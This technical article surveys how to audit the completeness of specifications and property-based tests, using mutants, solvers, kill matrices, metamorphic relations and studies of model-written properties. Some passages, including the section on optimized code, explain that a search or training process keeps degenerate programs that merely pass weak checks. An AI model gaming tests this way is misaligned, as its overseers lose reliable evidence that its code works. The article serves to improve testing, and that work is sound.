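FitSpec also compares which mutants each group of properties kills and suggests properties that may be redundant. Here it suggested that two laws about argument order, one for union and one for intersection, followed from the others. Braquehais and Runciman confirmed this and removed the two laws.

In the next smallest survivor, deleting 0 from the empty set gave {1}. Like the first insertion property, the one for deletion left the other values open. The stronger version covers them too:

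```
for all x, y, s: (x in delete(y, s)) == (x in s and x != y)
```

After a similar change to insertion, five properties remained and no mutant survived. The result is reliable in this case because the five properties determine which elements each output contains.

For the function that divides a set into parts, the same process reduced the number of survivors from 2,542 to 459, then 6, then none. Along the way, FitSpec reported that the original function violated one of the properties. The property was correct, and the function had a long-unnoticed bug that sometimes made it return its results in the wrong order.

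### Why a 100% kill rate can miss an empty heap

A *heap* is a data structure that gives quick access to its smallest item. Braquehais and Runciman tested a function that merges two heaps, with several laws that included this relative of associativity:

```
for all h, h1, h2:
  merge(h, merge(h1, h2)) == merge(h1, merge(h, h2))
```

This law killed all 2,000 mutants by itself, so FitSpec listed it as an apparently complete specification. But a `merge` that always returns an empty heap satisfies it, because both sides are then empty.

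FitSpec never tried that program, because the program is wrong on almost every input and FitSpec's mutants are wrong on only a few. The law compares outputs with one another, so a single altered output conflicts with the correct ones around it, but outputs that are all wrong in the same way do not conflict.

The additivity law, f(x + y) = f(x) + f(y), shows how large this effect can be. The earlier function multiplies by 3, with wraparound at one million. Each of its million inputs has 999,999 possible wrong outputs, so about a trillion mutants are wrong on exactly one input. Additivity kills all of them. Suppose a mutant changes only the output for `a`. Two other inputs add up to `a`, and their outputs still add up to the original value, so the mutant breaks the law. The kill rate is 100%, yet 999,999 wrong functions satisfy the law, including the function that always returns 0.

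A kill rate of 99% therefore applies only to the mutants that the tool generated. The properties may still let through more than 1% of all wrong programs, including the simplest ones.

A second law for heaps also killed every mutant:

```
for all x, h, h1:
  merge(h, insert(x, h1)) == insert(x, merge(h, h1))
```

Braquehais and Runciman explain that `insert` is built from `merge`, and FitSpec altered only the `merge` under test, so the mutants had to agree with a correct copy of the function. Even so, a `merge` that ignores its first heap and returns the second satisfies the law, since both sides are then `insert(x, h1)`.

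FitSpec lets the user add mutants by hand. When Braquehais and Runciman added the sort that appends the largest possible value, FitSpec correctly reported that the insertion law was incomplete. They suggest a future version could also generate functions that return a constant or one of their arguments. Until a tool does this, the tester can supply the programs from the first audit.

### Asking a solver for a second output

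Two different acceptable outputs for the same input are enough to show that a postcondition is incomplete. A solver, which searches for values that meet a set of logical conditions, can look for them directly:

```
find x, y, z such that
  valid(x) and spec(x, y) and spec(x, z) and y != z
```

Henniger and colleagues' uniqueness proof shows that no such values exist. If the specification is incomplete, the solver may return an example, which is more useful to the tester than a failed proof.

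The search can also go one input at a time. *VCSearch* (2024) uses a two-step version to recognise mathematical problems that have no answer or more than one. The solver Z3 finds a solution, and the program then excludes that solution and asks for another. Applied to the faulty sort-and-deduplicate task with the input [5, 3, 5], the procedure might run like this:

1. The solver returns [].
2. With [] excluded, it returns [3]. The specification is incomplete.
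3. With both excluded, it returns [5], and after that the right answer, [3, 5].
4. With all four excluded, it reports that there are no more.

If the solver finds no output at the first step, the specification is infeasible for that input. The solver may also run out of time. Testers often have to limit list lengths and number sizes, so a result of no second output holds only within those limits.

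A metamorphic relation needs a different query because it relates outputs for several inputs, so the solver has to choose a whole table of outputs. For the double-negation property, the unknowns are f(True) and f(False), and if the tester excludes the table for `not`, the solver returns the identity function. For functions on lists, the tester has to restrict the table to a few short lists to keep the number of unknowns manageable.

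Random search can replace a solver and takes less computation. *Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier* (2026) describes a system that takes a test case with a known answer and checks whether other outputs also satisfy the postcondition. It samples some of these outputs at random and makes others by slightly changing the right answer, because wrong outputs that pass often resemble the right one.

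All these checks reject specifications that deliberately allow several outputs. *Evaluating LLM-driven User-Intent Formalization for Verification-Aware Languages* (2024) gives the example of a function that returns the elements two lists share, where both [4, 5] and [5, 4] are acceptable. As with tied shortest paths, a tester can require `y` and `z` to differ in a way that matters, here in which elements they contain.

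A solver can also produce wrong outputs of a chosen kind. Nelson, Rivera and colleagues (2021) used one to examine checks that students had written for property-based testing. One assignment concerned *topological sorting*, which lists items so that each comes after the items it depends on. If 2 depends on 1 and 3 depends on 2, the answer is [1, 2, 3]. Nelson and colleagues split correctness into separate requirements and generated outputs that broke some of them:

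| Output | Requirement it breaks |
|---|---|
| [1, 2, 3, 4] | no new items |
| [1, 2] | no missing items |
| [1, 2, 3, 3] | no repeated items |
| [3, 1, 2] | right order |

Some students compared only the number of items in the input and output. Their checks reject the first three outputs in the table because the lengths are wrong. The output [1, 2, 4] passes because it has the right length, but it breaks two requirements, since 3 is missing and 4 is new. Nelson and colleagues had earlier used only outputs that broke a single requirement, and found that this had hidden some of the students' errors.

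### Testing specifications on altered outputs

*Spec-Harness* (Misu, Lopes and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to specifications of Java functions. The tool replaces the function's body with a fixed input and output, then uses a verifier to try to prove either that the specification accepts the pair or that it rejects it. If the verifier can prove neither, the tool leaves the pair out of the score.

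The tool tries up to five wrong values for each correct output. If the output is a whole number, the wrong values include zero and the numbers one and two above and below the output. The tool gives separate scores for accepting correct outputs and rejecting wrong ones. It also gives the precondition separate scores for admitting valid inputs and excluding invalid ones.

One example is a function that swaps the case of a letter and leaves other characters alone. A model wrote a postcondition that only required a lowercase letter to become some capital letter, so it allowed `a` to become `Q`. It allowed any result for other characters. The precondition was too strong, because it excluded valid inputs such as `+`. A single score wouldn't show the model that it had to strengthen the postcondition and weaken the precondition.

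Misu and colleagues examined 14,936 specifications that had passed a verifier. Language models wrote most of them, and two older tools wrote the rest. Of all the specifications, 22.7% had no postcondition. Only 35.6% both accepted at least three quarters of the correct outputs and rejected at least three quarters of the wrong ones.

Houdini, the tool with the highest verification rate, did especially badly. It starts with many candidate conditions and removes those that the verifier disproves. The verifier never disproves a precondition, so contradictory ones remain. In 90.7% of Houdini's verified specifications that had a postcondition, the precondition rejected every valid input in the tests.

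Misu and colleagues also gave the scores to coding agents as the agents wrote specifications. With the scores, OpenAI's Codex wrote specifications that met both thresholds on examples it had not seen for 75% of tasks on one benchmark, up from 60%, and for 41% on a harder one, up from 25%. Anthropic's Claude Code improved from 52% to 62% on the first benchmark, but the share of its specifications that passed verification fell from 86% to 74%, since stronger postconditions are harder to prove.

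Altered outputs are quick to check, but they cover only a few of the possible wrong answers. If the right answer is 10, the altered outputs are 8, 9, 11, 12 and 0. A postcondition that requires a positive multiple of 5 rejects all of these but still allows the wrong answers 5, 15 and 20. Two experienced programmers judged whether each of 100 specifications was adequate, and their verdict matched the tool's in 67 cases.

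An older measure, from the benchmark FormalBench, alters the code instead of the output and counts every failed verification as a kill. Misu and colleagues found that only 27% of these kills happened because the postcondition rejected the altered program. Most of the others were timeouts or unrelated errors, so even a postcondition that rules nothing out could score above zero.

### Having a model write the wrong program

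The most flexible way to audit a specification is to ask a language model for a program that satisfies it but does the task wrongly. Aggarwal and colleagues made 32 such attempts on each translated specification before reusing it. Agrawal (2026) measured how often such a search succeeds when the specification has a gap, in *When Correctness Feedback Erases Evidence*.

Agrawal took 12 tasks with specifications in Verus and removed one postcondition from each. Four models then searched for wrong programs, with three attempts per search. A program counted only if it met four conditions:

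- it verified against the weakened specification
- it failed to verify once the missing postcondition was restored
- it compiled and ran
- it gave a wrong answer on at least one official test

The results depended on what the model saw between attempts:

| Shown before the next attempt | Searches that succeeded |
|---|---|
| nothing | 59.0% |
| the previous program, with the results left blank | 49.3% |
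| the previous program with its verifier and test results | 27.1% |

Feedback made the search much worse, likely because the model used the test results to correct errors when the audit needed a program with errors. This pattern appeared with all four models in Verus, but not in Agrawal's Dafny and Lean experiments.

In *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing*, Kiele, Saad and colleagues (2026) found that feedback had the opposite effect. They asked models to write wrong Python programs that would pass a small set of tests, and used a much larger set to confirm that the programs were wrong. On 164 problems, Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded 12.2% of the time when it couldn't see the small set, 87.8% when it could, and 98.2% when it could also retry up to twice with feedback. A conventional tool that makes small edits according to fixed rules succeeded with 4.4% of its mutants.

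Kiele and colleagues told the model about failures on the tests it was supposed to pass, so correcting them helped, but Agrawal's feedback included tests that a successful wrong program had to fail. An auditor should therefore tell the model whether its program satisfies the specification, but not whether it gives the right answers. Kiele and colleagues' task was also easier, because their programs only had to pass tests on a handful of fixed inputs, whereas a program that exploits an incomplete property has to satisfy it on every input.

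A failed search is weak evidence that a specification is complete. Every specification in Agrawal's study had a gap, and even the best method missed it in 41% of searches. Repeating all 144 searches two days later helped only a little. The second run succeeded in 11 of the 59 cases where the first had failed.

When a search succeeds, the tester can use the wrong programs it finds to repair the specification. In a further experiment on 16 tasks, Agrawal had a model write programs from the weakened specifications. Of 48 programs, 42 satisfied the specification they were given, but only 14 satisfied the full one. After a model repaired the specifications using wrong programs from searches without feedback, 37 to 39 of 48 attempts succeeded, compared with 44 for the original full specifications.

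The wrong programs are also worth keeping as tests. *VeriScale* (2026) runs them on known inputs and stores each wrong output that the postcondition accepts, so that later specifications have to reject it. In *SWE-Proof* (2026), an auditing model tries to write a program that verifies but that a reader of the original request would call wrong. If it succeeds, the program becomes a test case and the specification goes back for revision.

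### Choosing the fewest rules that kill every mutant

After an audit, a tester may have more properties than they can afford to run, especially if each run is a long simulation. A *kill matrix* records which property kills which wrong program. This one covers six wrong versions of the sine function and four of the rules discussed earlier:

| Program | f(π − x) = f(x) | f(−x) = −f(x) | f(3x) = 3f(x) − 4f(x)<sup>3</sup> | f(π/2) = 1 |
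|---|---|---|---|---|
| always 0 | – | – | – | killed |
| always 1 | – | killed | killed | – |
| returns `x` | killed | – | killed | killed |
| 2 sin(x) | – | – | killed | killed |
| sin(\|x\|) | killed | killed | – | – |
| \|sin(x)\| | – | killed | killed | – |

The sign rule in the second column and the anchor in the last column each kill three of the six programs. Together they kill all six, which no single rule does.

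Finding the smallest such group is a *set-cover problem*, as Li and colleagues show for metamorphic relations. Each relation covers the mutants it kills, and the tester wants the fewest relations that cover them all. The problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case efficiently. The tester can try all 15 combinations of four relations, but 30 relations have about a billion combinations.

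The usual shortcut is a *greedy* method, which repeatedly picks the rule that kills the most remaining mutants. Here it starts with the triple-angle formula, which kills four. That leaves sin(|x|) and the program that always returns 0. No single rule kills both, so the greedy method ends up with three rules when two would be enough.

For q mutants, the greedy choice is at most 1 + ln q times as large as the smallest one, which is a factor of about 2.8 for six mutants and 7.9 for a thousand. Unless P = NP, no efficient method can guarantee a substantially better factor in general. For moderate numbers of relations, Li and colleagues also find the exact minimum with integer programming.

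A tester can first shrink the matrix by keeping one mutant for each type of fault. According to Li and colleagues, this is safe only if every relation that kills the representative also kills the other mutants in its group. Otherwise, the selected relations may miss some of them. For example, sin(|x|) and |sin(x)| both mishandle signs. If the tester keeps only |sin(x)|, the triple-angle formula kills it and seems to cover the whole group, but sin(|x|) satisfies the formula.

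Li and colleagues call a selection complete relative to a given set of mutants if it covers all of them. This is much weaker than a complete specification. The sign rule and the anchor kill all six programs in the matrix, but they accept f(x) = 2x/π, a straight line through zero that equals 1 at π/2. Both rules that the tester dropped would have rejected it.

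## How much do incomplete properties still help in practice?

Incomplete properties catch many accidental mistakes. For example, a programmer writing a sort might drop the last item or mishandle duplicates. Mistakes like these usually break several properties on some inputs, so a tester can notice them without a complete specification. In 10 of Goldstein and colleagues' 30 interviews at Jane Street, developers said property-based tests had found bugs their other methods had missed.

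### Eight faulty search trees

Hughes wrote eight faulty versions of the search-tree code, with three faults in `insert`, two in `delete` and three in `union`, which merges two trees. One `insert` discards the existing tree, for example, and one `union` sometimes keeps the wrong value when both trees contain the same key. Hughes tested these versions with several kinds of property, including two that need explaining:

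- An *invariant* requires every tree to be valid, with smaller keys on the left of each branch and larger keys on the right.
- A *model-based property* compares the tree with a simpler structure, here a sorted list of keys and values. Inserting a key into the tree and listing its contents must give the same result as inserting the key into the list.

| Kind of property | Faults found | Average tests to find a fault | Range for single properties and faults |
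|---|---|---|---|
| invariants | 3 of 8 | not measured | not measured |
| postconditions | 8 of 8 | 77 | 7.1 to 245 |
| metamorphic relations | 8 of 8 | 56 | 2.4 to 714 |
| model-based properties | 8 of 8 | 5.8 | 3.1 to 9.8 |

The timings leave out one fault, an `insert` that duplicates keys, because it corrupts the test trees and makes unrelated properties fail.

The invariants miss five faults because those faulty versions return valid trees with the wrong contents. Hughes notes that if every operation returned an empty tree, all the invariants would still hold.

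The model-based properties are complete, so they should find every fault, but completeness doesn't explain how quickly they find them. The postcondition and the model-based property for `union` are logically equivalent, yet for one fault the postcondition needed 50 tests on average and the model-based property 8.4. The postcondition looks up one random key in the merged tree, while the model-based property compares all the contents and so fails on any wrong value.

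Small exceptions in a property can make it much weaker. In one relation, inserting two keys in either order must give the same contents, with a special rule for equal keys. This relation caught three faults, while a simpler version that skips equal keys caught only one.

### How many relations approach a full oracle

A tester who can't write a model may be able to write several relations instead. *How Effectively Does Metamorphic Testing Alleviate the Oracle Problem?* (Liu, Kuo and colleagues, 2014) measured how many relations it takes to approach the results of an oracle that can supply every right answer.

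They gave students three hours of training and asked them to find relations for five Java programs of 153 to 929 lines. The students found 99 valid relations. Liu and colleagues then tested 4,733 mutants of the programs, each with one small change, and compared three ways of detecting the faults:

1. Run about 1,000 random inputs and count only crashes.
2. Run about 1,000 inputs and also check the relations.
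3. Run 1,000 random inputs and compare each output with that of the original program.

The third method acts as the full oracle. Their measure is the share of the gap between crashes and the oracle that the relations close:

```
gap closed = (found by relations − found by crashes)
             / (found by oracle − found by crashes)
```

| Program | Relations found | Relations needed to close 90% of the gap, on average | Gap closed by all relations |
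|---|---|---|---|
| finding nearest neighbours | 16 | 5 | 96% |
| simplifying a state machine | 16 | 4 | 103% |
| packing several knapsacks | 27 | 4 | 102% |
| multiplying sparse matrices | 22 | 3 | 118% |
| covering a set with few subsets | 18 | 6 | 100% |

Some figures exceed 100% because the relations generated inputs that the oracle's test run didn't include.

Alone, 19 of the 99 relations closed at least 90% of the gap, and 14 closed less than 10%. The averages of three to six come from arbitrary selections, but more varied selections tended to do better. Four assessors grouped similar relations, and Liu and colleagues picked relations from different groups. In 14 of the 20 assessor-program combinations, these selections found significantly more faults than random selections of the same size, and did so more consistently.

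The relations also exposed three real faults in the original programs, which Liu and colleagues had taken from published code. One line in the matrix program set the wrong element of an array, and 17 of the 22 relations revealed it.

### Why these figures don't carry over to optimized code

Both studies used faults that resemble human mistakes. Liu and colleagues explain their result with the *competent programmer hypothesis*, the assumption that a faulty program is close to the correct one. Suppose a program should compute x<sup>2</sup> but computes some other polynomial of degree 3 or less. The two polynomials agree on at most three inputs. If there are 1,000 possible inputs, the chance that the polynomials agree on three different inputs chosen at random is at most about six in a billion. Liu and colleagues compare each relation to one such input, so a few relations should be enough.

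This argument assumes that the fault has nothing to do with the checks. A search that keeps whatever passes at the inputs 1, 2 and 3 could arrive at this polynomial:

```
g(x) = x² + (x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3)
```

It equals x<sup>2</sup> only at those three inputs. At 4, for example, it gives 22 instead of 16. Drawing new inputs would expose this program, but if each input stands for a relation, the tester would have to add new relations.

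Hughes's results contain a striking example. One relation caught all eight faults by itself:

```
for all k, v, t1, t2:
  union(delete(k, t1), insert(k, v, t2)) has the same contents as
  insert(k, v, union(t1, t2))
```

If `insert`, `delete` and `union` always return an empty tree, both sides of the relation are empty, so it holds on every input. An implementation that stores nothing would therefore satisfy a relation that caught every planted fault.

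This implementation passes fifteen of Hughes's sixteen main relations. Hughes's generator builds its test trees with `insert`, so those trees are empty too, and the implementation passes even the relation that requires merging a tree with an empty one to change nothing. The relation it fails requires that looking up a newly inserted key return its value. A test reveals this failure only when two random keys are equal, which happens in about 3.3% of tests, so exposing the implementation takes about 30 tests on average.

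Like FitSpec's kill rates, these detection rates apply only to faults like the ones tested. A search keeps any program that passes, including programs with other kinds of faults. A set of relations that catches 99% of human mistakes may be very useful for code review but still unsafe as the only reward in training.

### Properties for model-written code

Programs written by language models fall between these cases. A model that makes one serious attempt at a task often makes the kinds of mistakes a person would. But sampling many attempts and keeping the first that passes, or training the model on the results, is a search for programs that pass.

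Most studies so far concern serious attempts at a task rather than degenerate programs. *Understanding the Characteristics of LLM-Generated Property-Based Tests in Exploring Edge Cases* (Tanaka, Tanaka and colleagues, 2025) compares property tests with tests that check for known answers, both written by Claude Sonnet 4. It uses 16 problems whose standard solutions fail in unusual cases, taken from HumanEval, a set of 164 small Python tasks.

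Each kind exposed 11 of the 16 faulty solutions, and together they exposed 13, since each caught two that the other missed. There were too few problems to establish which kind is better, but the four solutions that only one kind caught are informative.

One of the faults that only the property tests caught was in a function for Fibonacci numbers, which start 0, 1, 1, 2, 3, 5. The property was extremely weak:

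```
for n from 0 to 100: fib(n) >= 0
```

A program that always returns 0 satisfies this weak property, but the property still helped because its test ran the standard solution on larger inputs. The property test tried values up to 100, and the solution was too slow and timed out. The tests of known answers stopped at 35.

The known answers did better than the property tests where the generator was too narrow. For example, one function returns its second argument if the first is prime and its third otherwise. The standard solution wrongly treated 0 and negative numbers as prime. The known answers covered 0, −1 and −7, but every property test generated only values from 1 upward.

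Properties can also help a model correct its code. He, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *PGS*, had one model write a program and another write properties for it. When the program broke a property, the system chose the simplest failing input and sent it to the first model along with the broken property. The first version of the paper, *Use Property-Based Testing to Bridge LLM Code Generation and Validation* (2025), reported that this method solved 23.1% to 37.3% more problems on the first submission than established test-based methods. The 2026 revision reports a bug-fix rate 1.4 to 1.6 times that of the strongest debugging methods.

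A smaller experiment separates the effect of the explanation from the effect of finding more bugs. He and colleagues took programs that had already failed a known test and described the same failure in two ways. On hard problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-contest tasks, the results were:

| Feedback | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| none | 28.1% |
| the input, the expected output and the actual output | 32.0% |
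| the same failure as a broken property | 36.2% |

The property doubled the gain without detecting any additional failures. Feedback also helped more when the failing input was simpler. Averaged over three models, feedback with the shortest failing input raised the score on hard problems by 4.0 percentage points, compared with 2.2 for the longest.

He et al. also found that checking is easier for a model than solving. On 100 LiveCodeBench problems, a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 wrote correct programs for 63% and verified with 87% accuracy. On the 34 hard problems, the figures were 32.4% and 76.5%.

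Property tests still find faults in programs by stronger models. In *Can LLMs Test Their Own Code?*, Holloway, Wang and colleagues tested programs by GPT-4, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 that had passed all their unit tests. Between 2.8% and 15.3% failed a model-written property test. On MBPP+, a set of basic Python tasks, 3.6% to 7.4% of the programs that had also passed a hidden test suite still failed a property test. These figures support using property tests alongside unit tests, although a program can fail a property test because the property is wrong.

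### How often model-written properties are trivial or wrong

Vikram, Lemieux and colleagues (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Write Good Property-Based Tests?*, asked models to read the documentation of a Python function, list up to five properties and write a test for each. According to Naziri and colleagues, the best combination of model and prompt used GPT-4 and produced tests that ran and passed 41.74% of the time. The survey *Adaptive and AI-Augmented Security Testing* (2026) reports that the properties were often wrong or trivial, for example requiring only that the output have the right type.

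Later systems let the model run and revise its tests. One, Agentic-PBT, used Claude Opus 4.1 to test 933 Python modules and reported 984 likely bugs. Its developers reviewed 50 of the more convincing reports and judged 28 to be real. The other 22 were false alarms, even though the model had tried to remove these.

In October 2026, Naziri and colleagues applied the same system to ten large programs, including PostgreSQL and two compilers, using Claude Opus 5 and GLM-5.3-Flash. They filed 180 bug reports, 44 of which duplicated other people's reports. Maintainers confirmed 65 of the other 136, rejected three, and had not yet answered 68. The low number of rejections doesn't measure the tests' false-alarm rate, because it covers only failures that were reported. But the 65 confirmed bugs show that model-written properties can find faults in mature software. Most of the bugs produced wrong results,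 which a test that looks only for crashes would miss.

Researchers measure how weak properties are by counting how many mutants, or deliberately faulty programs, they reject. *Towards LLM-assisted High-Quality Property Generation for Solidity Smart Contracts* (Wahid, Hassan and colleagues, 2026) tested properties for smart contracts, which are programs that run on a blockchain. The best model-written properties, by Gemini 1.5 Pro, rejected 26.0% of mutants on average, and human-written ones rejected 31.7%. The models are old by now, but the properties written by human experts also missed most mutants.

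Le-Anh, Le and Nguyen (2026), in *Teaching Code LLMs to Reason with Intermediate Formal Specifications*, studied assertions, which are conditions checked while a program runs. They asked three open models to add assertions to correct programs and scored the results in two ways:

| Model | Holds in correct runs | Rejects faulty versions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 0.28 | 0.17 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 0.52 | 0.20 |
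| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 0.63 | 0.26 |

The larger models wrote far fewer wrong assertions, but their assertions were only slightly better at rejecting faults. For a program that merges overlapping intervals, a trivial assertion would be that the list's length is at least zero, and a wrong one would be that the intervals don't overlap before the program has merged them.

Training on assertions that had passed both checks raised the first score by up to 55.8% and the second by up to 358.1%, relative to the untrained models. In *Beyond Superficial Tests*, Li, Liu and colleagues strengthen properties without training, by having a model write wrong programs that satisfy them.

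### Combining relations with known answers

Tests with known answers can rule out many programs that satisfy the relations, and relations can rule out many programs that pass those tests. A lecture at Chalmers University of Technology calls a round-trip check plus unit tests "quite effective testing" for base 64, a way of writing arbitrary bytes as ordinary characters. The unit tests help because the round trip alone misses a misunderstanding of the format.

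A route planner shows how the two kinds of check work together. The function `f(G, a, b)` should return the shortest distance between towns `a` and `b` in the road network `G`, where all roads run both ways. The tester uses three relations:

- Swapping the two towns doesn't change the distance.
- The distance from `a` to `c` is at most the distance from `a` to `b` plus the distance from `b` to `c`.
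- Doubling the length of every road doubles the distance.

The tester also knows two answers for a small network in which a 2 km road joins A to B and a 3 km road joins B to C. The distance from A to C is 5 km, and the distance from A to B is 2 km.

| Program | Swap | Detour | Doubling | A to C is 5 | A to B is 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| always returns 0 | passes | passes | passes | fails | fails |
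| adds up all the roads in the network | passes | passes | passes | passes | fails |
| stores the two answers, otherwise returns 0 | fails | fails | fails | passes | passes |
| correct | passes | passes | passes | passes | passes |

The first two programs satisfy all the relations, and the third matches both known answers, but only the correct program passes all five checks. The second known answer is needed because the road lengths in this network happen to add up to the distance from A to C.

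The third program fails the relations only if the tester starts from the examples whose answers the program stores. On a random network, it returns 0 before and after every change, just like the first program, so the tester should use the known examples as source inputs. Swapping the towns in the first example gives 0 instead of 5, doubling the road lengths gives 0 instead of 10, and the detour through B gives an upper limit of 2 + 0, which is less than the stored answer of 5.

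The five checks are still incomplete. A program can pass them if it is correct for networks of three towns but returns 0 for all larger ones, because no relation connects networks of different sizes. The tester could add the relation that a dead-end road to a new town leaves the distances between the old towns unchanged. The program would then fail, because adding a fourth town to the example would change its answer from 5 to 0.

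### The cost of another property

Each new property may exclude more wrong programs, but it may also be wrong. Suppose the tester adds the rule that building a direct road between two towns shortens the distance between them. Like the strict inequalities discussed earlier, this rule excludes the program that always returns 0, but it can also reject a correct program. If someone builds a winding 7 km road from A to C, the shortest distance stays at 5 km.

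The risk of including a wrong property grows with the number of properties. If each has an independent 5% chance of being wrong, a set of ten has a 40% chance of containing at least one wrong property, and a set of twenty has a 64% chance. Tanaka and colleagues had to discard 7 of 146 property tests, spread over 5 of the 16 problems. Tests with known answers weren't safer when a model wrote the answers. The team discarded 48 of 468 such tests, and 12 problems had at least one bad test.

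People also propose invalid relations. Liu and colleagues' students proposed 11 alongside the 99 valid ones, although a trainer could usually spot an invalid one in less than a minute. In ordinary testing, a wrong property wastes the time it takes to investigate a false alarm. In a search it can do more harm, because if only one function is correct and that function violates the property, any program that satisfies all the properties must be wrong.

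How much another property helps depends on the checks already in place. In *Improving The Effectiveness of Automatically Generated Test Suites Using Metamorphic Testing*, Saha and Kanewala (2020) added metamorphic relations to tests for four classes in a Java linear algebra library. Automatically generated tests killed many more mutants with the relations added. But compared with the developers' own tests, the relations killed additional mutants in only one of the four classes.

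He et al. reduce the risk by discarding any property that contradicts a known answer. With filtering, verification accuracy rose from 87% to 93%, and from 76.5% to 88.2% on hard problems. The filter removes properties that are too strict, but it can't remove trivial ones, because a correct answer never contradicts them. The audits described earlier can find trivial properties. If a proposed property rejects none of the degenerate programs and mutants that pass the existing checks, it adds a chance of a false alarm with little evidence of benefit.
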